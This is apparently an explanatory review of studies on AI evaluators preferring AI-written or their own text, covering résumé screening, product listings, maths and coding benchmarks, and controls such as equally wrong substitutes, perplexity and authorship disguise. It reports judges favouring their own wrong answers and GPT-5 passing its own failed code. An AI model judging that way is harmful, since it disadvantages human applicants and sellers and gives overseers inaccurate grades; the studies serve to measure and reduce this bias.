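Xu and colleagues used 2,245 résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site. Job seekers in 24 occupations had written them before chatbots were in wide use. Nine models each wrote a new summary from the rest of the résumé, in a single sentence of 30 to 80 words, roughly the length of the middle half of the human summaries. Each model then acted as the evaluator, choosing between its own summary and the human one. It saw only the two summaries, in random order.

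To measure the preference, the researchers borrowed two ideas from research on algorithmic fairness. Statistical parity requires that two groups receive a good outcome equally often, whatever their merits. Here the groups are summaries by the evaluator (*S* = 1) and summaries by somebody else (*S* = 0), and *Y′* = 1 means that the evaluator picked the summary. The departure from parity is

P(*Y′* = 1 | *S* = 1) − P(*Y′* = 1 | *S* = 0).

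Every pair has one winner, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and an evaluator with a gap of *g* points picks its own summary in (100 + *g*)/2 percent of pairs. With a gap of 82 points, it picks its own summary in 91 percent of pairs and the human one in 9 percent. Xu and colleagues describe gaps like this as the percentage by which a model is "more likely" to choose its own text, which understates the preference, since 91 is about ten times 9.

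Eight of the nine models had a clear gap of 26 to 98 points in their own favour. The exception was the smallest, a version of Llama with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

A gap in parity might only mean that models write better summaries than job seekers do, which wouldn't be surprising. Equal opportunity is the measure meant to deal with this. Let *Y* = 1 mark the summary that really is the better of the two. The gap is now

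P(*Y′* = 1 | *S* = 1, *Y* = 1) − P(*Y′* = 1 | *S* = 0, *Y* = 1),

or how often the better summary wins when the evaluator wrote it, minus how often the better summary wins when a person did.

If the model's summary is better in 60 of 100 pairs, an evaluator that always picks the better summary has a parity gap of 20 points (60 against 40) and an equal-opportunity gap of zero. An evaluator that picks its own summary in 57 of those 60 pairs (95%), but picks the human summary in only 10 of the 40 pairs where the human one is better (25%), has an equal-opportunity gap of 70 points.

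### Two substitutes for quality

There is no ground truth for which summary is better, so Xu and colleagues tried a set of text measurements and a group of human annotators as substitutes.

The measurements went into a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each feature of a summary contributes to its chance of winning. The features include word count, the share of long words, the use of pronouns, scores for tone such as "analytic" and "authentic", and the overlap between the summary and the rest of the résumé. Another term, with coefficient β, marks the evaluator's own summary. The gap that remains when the measured features are equal is

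(e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1).

For GPT-4o, β is about 2.3, so e^β is about 10. If two summaries have the same measurements, the odds are about ten to one that GPT-4o picks its own, which corresponds to the gap of 82 points. The gaps for the other larger models were 79 points for Llama 3.3, 78 for Qwen 2.5, 72 for DeepSeek-V3 and 67 for GPT-4-turbo. Smaller models had much smaller gaps, with 28 points for Mistral-7B and 12 for a three-billion-parameter Llama.

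Strictly speaking, this regression doesn't estimate equal opportunity, because it includes no measure of which summary is better. It uses the measured features as a proxy for quality, and they are a poor one. Word count doesn't measure clarity, for example, and two summaries could match on every feature even though any recruiter would call one worse. Several of the features also help make AI style recognisable, so holding them equal may remove some of the preference the researchers wanted to measure.

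The comparison is also difficult because the models had to write a single sentence, while the median human summary has three. Pairs with nearly equal measurements are probably rare, which would make the estimate for such pairs depend heavily on the regression's assumptions. The 82 points could therefore be too high or too low.

The human annotators are the better substitute. Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three people worked on each of six comparisons, and each person judged 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own summaries over the human ones, even when the annotators thought the human summary was better.

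But the annotators and the models had different tasks. The annotators saw the full résumé and picked the summary that represented it more effectively, while the models picked the stronger candidate without seeing the résumé. A summary that oversells the applicant should therefore lose with a careful annotator but may well win with a model. That would be a real defect in the model as a screener, but it would come from taking large claims at face value, not from favoring AI prose.

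### What the rewriting added

The text measurements can't fully correct for the extra facts in the new summaries. Overlap with the rest of the résumé measures how much of the résumé a summary reflects, but it doesn't give a nursing qualification more weight than a hobby.

For this reason, Xu and colleagues' most informative result is probably the one for summaries that the models only polished. With the same text controls, the larger models still favoured their own versions by 47 to 69 points, picking them in roughly 74 to 84 percent of pairs. GPT-4o's gap fell from 82 points to 49. Some of that fall must be due to the absence of new facts, but a polished summary also stays closer to the original in style, so the two causes are hard to separate.

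Even the polishing sometimes changed an applicant's claims. The smallest Llama's version of the customer-service summary mentioned "driving business growth", which the applicant had never claimed. An evaluator that believes such additions will prefer the polished version partly because it contains more claims, or stronger ones.

The product experiment by Laurito and colleagues controls for information about as well, because the AI writers worked from a list of the human listing's features. The two cleanest tests, one using polished summaries and the other product listings, both show a large preference that would be hard to attribute entirely to extra facts.

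### Judging the object and judging the text

The two teams' checks on quality also measure different things. Laurito and colleagues had their assistants choose between items, as the models did. Xu and colleagues used controls and annotators to account for how well the summary was written. If those controls worked perfectly, they would show how much the model favours its own text beyond what the quality of the writing justifies.

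Whether to subtract the effect of writing quality when measuring bias depends on the job. For a copywriter, subtracting it makes sense, because writing well is part of the work. For a welder, the unadjusted parity gap is closer to the actual harm, and subtracting the effect of better writing would leave part of that harm out. The gap should be measured on the polished summaries, so that it doesn't reflect any added facts.

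In both designs, the two texts in each pair describe the same product or the same applicant. Differences in quality between products or applicants therefore can't explain the evaluator's preference. But because no pair includes a better and a worse option, the experiments can't show how often a good candidate with a plain summary would lose to a weak one with a polished summary.

### Its own text or any AI text

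Xu and colleagues call their main result self-preference, but only their tests between models can distinguish it from a general preference for AI style. The table shows how strongly each evaluator favoured its own text over a rival model's, in points. Negative numbers mean it preferred the rival's text. The last two columns show gaps calculated from the regression coefficients with the formula given earlier.

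| Evaluator | Rival writer | New summaries, no controls | New summaries, text controls | Polished summaries, text controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28 | 12 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 | 69 | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39 | −18 | −21 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | 45 | 5 | −25 |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | 2 | −3 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | −7 | 2 | 6 |

These gaps are mostly much smaller than those against human writers. In the column for new summaries with text controls, the three gaps of 5 points or less are too small to distinguish from zero. The test using annotators' judgements found no statistically significant self-preference for any of the three models, but it wasn't sensitive enough to detect a moderate one. For example, the estimate for Llama 3.3 against GPT-4o was 13 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −22 to 47. These results don't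 support the claim in the paper's abstract that models consistently prefer their own résumés to those of other models.

All three evaluators more or less agreed that GPT-4o's polished summaries were the weakest. DeepSeek and Llama both preferred their own versions to GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o also preferred theirs, so this does not look like self-preference. DeepSeek and Llama were the only pair in which each model preferred its own version to the other's, and they did so by just 8 and 6 points.

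Żatuchin came to a similar conclusion about the products, papers and films. Five models served as both writers and judges. If a model favored its own writing, it should choose its own pitches more often than its general liking for AI pitches and the other judges' liking for its pitches would predict. Żatuchin found no detectable preference of this kind. A small one could still exist, since only one of the five writers each model judged was itself.

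So both teams mostly measured AI-for-AI preference, perhaps with a little self-preference. This is better news for applicants who use AI than the paper on résumés suggests. They probably don't need to guess which chatbot the employer uses, because a summary from almost any capable model should bring most of the advantage, though applicants who write their own summaries would still miss out on it.

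### From pairs to a shortlist

Xu and colleagues simulated a shortlist to see what the preference might do in practice. In each run, they drew five candidates from one occupation and entered each twice, once with the human-written summary and once with one written by the evaluator. The evaluator, which was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3, then picked four of the ten entries. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each of the 24 occupations. An evaluator with no preference for either writer should pick two entries of each kind on average.

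They report that entries with the evaluator's summary were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting and smallest in agricultural and automotive jobs. If "60 percent more likely" is meant literally, the AI summaries took about two and a half of the four places. But the paper uses the same phrase for percentage-point gaps in the tests on pairs. If the simulation's figures are also percentage-point gaps, a figure of 60 means the AI summaries took more than three of the four places.

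The simulation is more realistic than the pairs in one respect, because its five candidates differ in substance as well as style. An evaluator that strongly favoured two candidates could have shortlisted both versions of each, giving a two-and-two split however much it preferred AI prose, but this didn't happen for any occupation.

The experiment is less realistic in other respects. Exactly half the entries used the evaluator's own model, and the evaluator saw summaries without the work history behind them. The summary would probably matter less if the evaluator saw full résumés. If nearly every applicant used a chatbot, the average advantage of using one would shrink, but the few who didn't would be competing mostly against applicants with polished summaries.

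### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues designed both of their remedies on the theory that a model favours its own text because it can recognise that text. The first remedy instructs the model to ignore a résumé's origin. The second takes a majority vote among the main model and the two smallest Llamas.

| Evaluator | Gap before | Gap with the instruction | Gap with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
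| Llama 3.3 | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction worked well for Llama but rather poorly for the other two. DeepSeek still picked its own summary in 80 percent of pairs, with a gap of 60 points.

Much of the panel's large improvement may come from randomness. If the two small models flipped coins, they would both vote against the main model, and so overrule it, a quarter of the time. That alone would halve any gap, from 82 to 41 for GPT-4o, from 79 to about 40 for Llama and from 72 to 36 for DeepSeek. The real panel did better than coin flips would, but not by a wide margin.

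Coin flips would also halve the main model's ability to tell strong candidates from weak ones. A small model might show no preference for AI text because it judges fairly, or because it can barely judge at all. A model that always answered "A" would look unbiased in this test, because the order of the summaries is random. Xu and colleagues report how far the preference fell, but not whether the panel still recognised the better candidates, which an employer would need to know before using the panel.

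### Newer models

None of the models in either set of experiments is newer than 2024. One test that includes current models, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, is similar to the résumé experiments. Its models, which include GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, both write and judge the applications.

One of its analyses breaks a model's preference for its own cover letters into parts. For each feature of the text, the researchers took the difference between the model's letters and the average, then multiplied it by how much the same model rewarded that feature as a judge. The largest contribution for any model came from similarity to the job advertisement, followed by ease of reading. An employer might reasonably care about both, although a chatbot can match a letter to an advertisement without the applicant being any better suited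 to the job.

The preference in that study's title is for certain AI writers over others. The study is therefore more useful for predicting which chatbot will help an applicant most than for estimating how much applicants who write their own letters are disadvantaged.

The older results also don't clearly show whether the problem grows as models improve. Xu and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models, but the two full-sized OpenAI models they tested gave mixed results. GPT-4o had a larger gap than the older GPT-4-turbo when the models wrote new summaries (82 points against 67), but a smaller one when they only polished the applicant's own (49 against 63).

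## Experiments where the better answer is known

Unlike résumé summaries and product listings, mathematics, coding and factual questions have answers that a program can check, either by comparing a final answer with the correct one or by running the code. When a model prefers its own solution to a competing one, these checks show whether the preference was justified.

These experiments mostly test self-preference rather than the broader preference of AI evaluators for AI text seen with advertisements and résumés. They are useful here because they show how much of an apparent bias can have another explanation.

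### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as judges. Each judge first answered questions from three benchmarks: 500 maths problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and the Python programming tasks in MBPP+. It then compared its answers with those of seven rival models, ranging from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and could choose either answer or declare a tie. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and if it picked a different answer each time, the researchers counted a tie.

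The informative pairs are those in which exactly one answer is right. Self-preference is legitimate when the judge picks its own answer and that answer is right, and harmful when it picks its own wrong answer over a right one. Chen and colleagues measure the two as

legitimate share = own answer picked and right / own answer picked,

harmful rate = own answer picked and wrong / own answer wrong.

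When strong models picked their own answers, they were right about 95 to 97 percent of the time on MATH500 and 81 to 89 percent of the time on the other two benchmarks. But Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own maths answer in 86 percent of the cases where that answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

These figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge has the right answer in 95 of 100 such pairs. It picks its own answer in 94 of those 95 and in four of the five pairs where it is wrong. Its legitimate share is then 94 out of 98, or 96 percent, and its harmful rate is four out of five, or 80 percent.

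A judge that always picked its own answer without reading either one would have a legitimate share of 95 percent in this example. A high share therefore shows that the model writes good answers, but not that it compared them well.

The 86 percent figure is also less reliable than it looks. It is an unweighted average over the seven rivals, and the rate was 100 percent against five of them. Weak rivals rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so each of those 100 percent rates probably comes from a handful of problems. The other two rivals, GPT-4o and Mistral Small, probably supplied most of the cases, and the rates against them were 53 and 50 percent.

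Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models favour themselves more when they are wrong. On MATH500 this is clear for the Qwen models, whose harmful rate rises from 57 percent in the smallest to 86 percent in the largest. The rate hardly differs between the Llama models, at 33 percent for the 3-billion-parameter version and 34 percent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

### An equally wrong answer from another model

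A judge may pick its own wrong answer for reasons other than favouring itself. Suppose it calculates that a triangle has an area of 12, when the correct answer is 15. It will probably repeat the mistake while judging and so reject a rival's 15, and it might do this no matter who wrote the solution that ends in 12. Or the problem may be too hard for it, so that it more or less guesses.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem, while keeping the rival's right answer. If the judge favours the substitute as often as it favoured its own answer, the original result shows only that it judges this problem badly. Self-preference is only the amount by which the judge favours its own answer more often than the substitute.

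Their accounting uses three quantities. Acc is the share of pairs in which the judge's answer really is the better one. LSP is the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer in those pairs, and ILSP is the same probability in the pairs where its answer is worse. (ILSP corresponds to the harmful rate above. LSP differs from the legitimate share, because it starts from the pairs where the judge's answer is better, not from those where the judge picks it.) The bias is how much more often the judge picks itself than it deserves:

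bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP).

For example, a judge with an Acc of 0.8, an LSP of 0.95 and an ILSP of 0.6 receives unearned credit of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and loses deserved credit of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so its bias is 0.08. It picks itself 88 percent of the time but deserves to win 80 percent. If its ILSP were only 0.2, the two terms would cancel and the bias would be zero, even though the judge would still make mistakes in both directions. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on ILSP.

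Now suppose the same judge favours another model's wrong answer 55 percent of the time. Then only five of the 60 points in its ILSP arise because the answer is its own, and self-preference accounts for 0.01 of the 0.12 in unearned credit.

### How much self-preference remained

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier sets of experiments with this control, but they report the main result inconsistently. In the introduction, they write that evaluator uncertainty explains an average of 89.6 percent of measured self-preference, and in the conclusion they give the remainder as 10.4 percent. In the abstract, however, they write that 51 percent of examples remain statistically significant and cover 89.6 percent of the total self-preference, which seems to mean that most of it survived the control.

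The detailed results support the introduction. The average reduction is almost exactly 89.6 percent across the 50 experiments that don't involve news summaries, and about 93.5 percent when the four news experiments are included.

The average hides large differences between models. In many experiments, the judge favoured other models' wrong answers more than its own, and these negative results offset the positive ones. The table gives some examples, in percentage points.

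| Judge | Benchmark | Preference for own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21 | −4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MATH500 | 41 | −2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 19 | −13 |

In the first three rows, about a third of the preference remains, much more than a tenth. The maths result for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 wrong answers, but the other two results are based on more.

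Even this excess might arise because the judge agrees with its own final answer, rather than because it likes its own work. The other model may have made a different mistake, and a judge that calculates 12 will prefer a solution that ends in 12 to one that ends in 17. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the excess was then 13 points for Llama 3.3, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. For the other eight judges it was around zero or negative. So a few of the stronger models seem to prefer something in their own working or wording, but most of the models tested don't.

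### Criteria that a program can check

An evaluator can also grade one answer at a time against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried this with 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and turned each test that the code had to pass into a criterion. They then counted how often each judge marked failed tests as passed. GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own code as with code from unrelated models. For most of the other judges, the ratio was below 2.

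That striking ratio is relative to an error rate on other models' code that was probably very low, since GPT-5 graded 97 percent of all the criteria correctly.

Pombal and colleagues considered whether GPT-5's own mistakes were harder to spot. They grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. General difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but GPT-5 could still have a misunderstanding of its own. It could misread a task, write code that fails for that reason, and then approve the code because it misreads the task again. Having GPT-5 judge a substitute program with the same bug would separate this from self-preference.

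Their other objective benchmark, IFEval, leaves less room for misreading because its criteria are instructions such as "no commas". GPT-5's ratio on IFEval was about 1.5, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

### Gold judgments

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a gold judgment, the majority verdict of three models not under test: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Its DBG score is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the majority of the three models picks that judge's answer.

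Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3 percent of comparisons. The panel preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5 percent, so Qwen's result is not evidence of self-preference. If anything, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers.

In this study larger models were less biased, which seems to contradict the higher harmful rates that Chen and colleagues found for stronger models on maths problems. The formula for bias shows how both can be true. A large model that has the better answer 90 percent of the time, with an LSP of 0.97 and an ILSP of 0.6, would have a bias of only about 0.03, because its own answer is rarely the worse one. A small model that has the better answer 30 percent of the time, with an LSP of 0.8 and an ILSP of 0.5, would have a bias of 0.29.

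The very high scores of small models may have little to do with self-preference, though. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points. A judge that chose at random would score about the same if the panel preferred its answers 8 percent of the time. Roytburg and colleagues tested this pairing with their control. The model gave its own worse answers a probability of 49.8 percent, and other models' equally poor answers almost the same. It apparently couldn't tell good answers from bad ones, and choosing at random produces a high DBG score when a model's own answers are usually worse.

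The accuracy of a gold judgment depends on the panel that makes it. In a check on 100 questions, the panel and human annotators gave Llama 3.1 70B similar win rates against a smaller Llama (66 and 63 percent), but they agreed on only 74 of the questions. Many larger models have DBG scores of two or three points, which is about the size of the gap between the panel's win rate and the human one.

### Pairs of equal quality

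A 2026 follow-up, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues), compares answers rated about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 open-ended questions on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders, and a win counted only if the model picked the same answer both times.

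The researchers subtracted a baseline measured on pairs in which neither answer was the judge's own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 43 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19 percent, against a baseline of 42 percent. Overall, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral. It would be odd for so many models to favour others' answers if self-preference were a general property of language models.

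Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove the effect of a judge's general tastes in style, but it doesn't do this very well. Each pair of outside answers counts twice, with each answer serving once as the target, so the baseline equals half the rate at which the judge chooses consistently. This corrects for indecision, but a judge that likes bullet points and also writes a lot of them would still pick its own answers more often than the baseline because of its taste in style.

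One way around this is to remove the prose. In a blind test in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. They then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 1.09 points more than it gave the others', but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. (This excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.)

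### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that works through the problem before answering might notice its own mistake. Chen and colleagues found that this helped a good deal with maths. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote out its reasoning first, its harmful rate on MATH500 fell from 57 to 19 percent. The rate for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 71 to 56 percent, and to 35 percent with a version trained for long reasoning. The improvement on MMLU was smaller.

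Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped inconsistently. In their rerun of the maths test, it barely changed how often Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers (50 percent without reasoning, 47 with it), while the excess over its rate for other models' wrong answers rose from 9 to 19 points. The new control therefore doesn't fully explain the disagreement with Chen and colleagues. Part of it may come from scoring, since Chen and colleagues count outright choices and ties, while Roytburg and colleagues average probabilities.

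Their results are somewhat more favorable to reasoning than their conclusion suggests. The excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and benchmark, including all five on MMLU. The comparison is rough because the figures with and without reasoning pool the cases differently.

The other studies give little evidence that more reasoning reduces the bias. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on IFEval. In *Beyond the Surface*, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B had a DBG score of 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version. Yang and colleagues found that asking a judge to explain itself first sometimes made its bias slightly worse. They had more success when the judge chose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decided the result. This cut the bias of four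 strongly self-favouring models by an average of 31.5 percent.

Reasoning probably helps a judge that can solve the problem on a second attempt, but there is no consistent evidence that reasoning removes a judge's preference for its own text.

### Why human writers are a different case

Nearly all of these experiments compare models with other models, and their controls would hide a general preference for AI prose. In the equally-wrong-answer control, the substitute is also AI-written. A judge that favored all AI prose would favor the substitute as much as its own answer, so the subtraction would remove that preference from the result. Gold judgments can hide it too, because if the panel's three models share the judge's preference for AI style, that preference becomes part of the standard. Self-preference could therefore fall to almost zero in these tests while the same models kept choosing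 AI-written pitches over human ones.

The news summaries are a partial exception. Roytburg and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare their own summaries with rival summaries, some written by people. When the judge's own summary was the worse one, the judge favoured it 18 to 23 points less than it favoured equally inferior summaries by other models. But the published averages don't show how the human writers fared, because they combine human and AI rivals and because GPT-5 decided which summaries were better.

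A more direct test would replace the judge's wrong answer with a person's equally wrong answer and see whether the judge's support fell. It would still only cover tasks where the judge can check the content, such as maths problems. A judge choosing a kettle from online listings can't test the product, so it has to rely on the price, the ratings and the prose. That leaves a preference for AI style more room to determine which kettle it picks.

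## Experiments on what the evaluator responds to

A shopping agent that picks the kettle with the chatbot-written listing could be responding to the listing's author, its familiar wording or its clarity. Favouring a listing because a machine wrote it would be close to nepotism. Clarity is a more defensible reason, particularly where the writing is part of what the evaluator should judge. A preference for familiar wording is harder to classify, because it isn't a preference for machines but would still penalise good writers whose prose doesn't resemble a model's.

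Researchers have tried four ways to separate these explanations. For each explanation, the table shows what should happen to the preference for AI text if that explanation fully accounted for it.

| Experiment | Author's identity | Familiar wording | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to recognise its own text | Grows | No change | No change |
| Compare equally predictable texts | No change | Disappears | No change |
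| Disguise the wording but keep it clear | Shrinks | Shrinks | No change |
| Change only the author label | Follows the label | No change | No change |

Real results are messier, because clear prose is often predictable and a model may guess the author from the wording.

### Training a model to recognise its own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They showed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model pairs of news summaries and asked, in separate prompts, which summary the model had written and which was better. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time. All three models were best at recognising their own summaries, and preferred them most strongly, when the other summary was written by a human.

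The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. After 500 training examples, both were right more than 90 percent of the time. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

As a check, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies of GPT-3.5 on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or the number of vowels of two summaries. These copies fell on the same line, so the line probably isn't a quirk of recognition training. But a third factor could still explain it. For example, training made GPT-3.5 more confident in its answers, which could raise both its recognition and preference scores. They acknowledged that their correlation didn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

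Later work suggests that models often claim a text as their own because they prefer it, rather than the other way around. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested up to 21 models and found that they tended to claim whichever text they judged better. The models were nearly perfect at telling their own text from a weaker model's, but did worse than chance when the other text came from a stronger model. A model that could recognize its own style shouldn't systematically claim a stronger model's text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) similarly suggests that the original finding may arise because models write in a style they already judge to be good.

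*Know Thyself?* (2025) casts even more doubt on whether models can recognise their own writing. It tested ten models on texts written by the same ten, so a model that always denied having written a text would be right about 90 percent of the time. Most of the models did worse than that, and when asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance.

Evaluators can probably still recognise their own text to some extent. When St. Amand and colleagues adjusted for the models' ratings on a public leaderboard, 21 of 23 evaluators still picked their own text from a pair more often than chance. Training three models to recognise their own text also made them prefer it more often in pairs, by a median of 25 points. The effect could carry over to a benchmark where the judge ranks many answers, so it isn't only a habit of picking the same option in a familiar prompt.

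Recognition can therefore strengthen self-preference in a model trained to recognise its own output, but this doesn't show that recognition causes the preference in ordinary models. Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference when a judge recognised its own output, but the same pattern would appear if the judge claimed as its own whatever text it considered good.

A model's ability to recognise its own text can't explain much of its preference for AI-written descriptions of products, papers and films. Żatuchin estimates self-preference for these texts at 1.9 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points. A model might still recognise and favour machine writing in general, a possibility that the experiments with labels address.

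### Familiar wording

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Perplexity summarises how surprising the model finds a whole text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token).

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives every token a probability of one quarter. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it generated the words using those same probabilities.

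Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that models favour their own answers because they favour familiar text. The researchers took conversations in which people had chosen between two models' answers, sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity, and compared the models' choices with the people's. Four of the six models in this analysis favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, most of them chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models'.

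The idea would also explain why AI models prefer AI-written text. Models trained on similar data may predict each other's prose better than human prose. They would then all favour AI-written listings without recognising who or what wrote them.

GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference in the study, but the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities. It agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other answer. The evidence for the perplexity explanation therefore comes from weaker models, several of which had little self-preference. The researchers later found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more than people did.

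Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested the idea on model families. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four families, but no judge assessed its own answers. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges. Answers from a judge's own family were also about twice as predictable to it, with a typical perplexity of 2, compared with 4 for answers from other families.

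The odds that a judge supported an answer were about 35 percent higher if the answer came from the judge's own model family. After the researchers accounted for predictability, the odds were about 12 percent higher, a 61 percent reduction in the effect on the scale they used. They present the 61 percent as a description and don't claim that familiarity causes that share of the preference.

Two other results suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues looked at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. Among these, judges still wrongly passed their own code about 1.5 times as often as other models' code, although on medical answers the ratio was almost exactly 1. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that a judge comparing English and Chinese answers favoured English more than the difference in perplexity could explain.

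These results are all correlations. Predictable text may also be plainer, more grammatical or closer to the answer the judge would have given. Controlling for perplexity can therefore remove some of the judge's response to clarity or to ideas that match its own answer, along with its response to familiar words.

If familiarity turns out to be the main cause, it would be a weak justification for the preference. How predictable a listing is to a model depends largely on the model's training data and has little to do with the kettle being sold.

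### Disguising the author

Rewording a text is a more direct test because the researcher tries to change only the wording. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and give a short reason for each answer. The models then judged pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. The most important cases are those in which the judge's own answer was the wrong one.

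The researchers replaced just two words in each judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then recognised their answers less often and chose the rival's correct answer more often. Mistral Small, for example, went from 27 to 34 percent correct in these cases, and Kimi K2 from 29 to 32 percent.

Mahbub and Feng tested whether the synonyms had just made the answers slightly worse. They gave the same pairs to models that had written neither answer, and the synonyms affected these models' judgments much less. Thirty human annotators also compared 500 original answers with their altered versions and showed no detectable preference for either.

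The researchers conclude that the swap works by disguising the author, but some of their figures don't fit that explanation well. Mistral Small identified its own answers only 8 percent of the time even before the swap, yet it chose its own wrong answer over a right one in 73 percent of cases. In a similar test with computer code, changing the style raised Llama 3.3's accuracy against GPT-4o from 39 to 50 percent, although Llama had recognised its own code in only 7 percent of cases beforehand. The altered wording may have affected these judges without their identifying the author. Familiarity could explain that, since a synonym the model wouldn't have chosen makes its text less predictable to it.

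The raw figures also overstate self-preference here. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their equally-wrong-answer control to the same reading test, Llama 4 Scout's preference for its own wrong answers fell from 35 points to 6.5, and two smaller models no longer showed any preference for theirs.

Next, Mahbub and Feng disguised the answers more thoroughly by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both were in the judge's own style. The judges then recognised their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often. If style were the only cue, their preference for their own answers should have fallen further.

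The researchers attribute this to the judges choosing the answer they agreed with once no difference in style remained. To compare the two influences, they swapped the reasoning, pairing the judge's chosen option with the rival's reasoning and the rival's option with the judge's. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when it came with reasoning in their own words, so for them style could outweigh agreement. The two weaker models showed no such effect.

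Agreement could also complicate other tests. Żatuchin points to an earlier experiment in which models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. A model's own passage repeats the answer the model would give without it, so the model could favor the passage because of that answer.

Opinion should matter less for résumés or product listings. Two summaries of the same applicant's career usually don't contradict each other, so style can have more influence on the evaluator's choice. Żatuchin reports that, for the open-ended answers Chen and colleagues tested in *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half.

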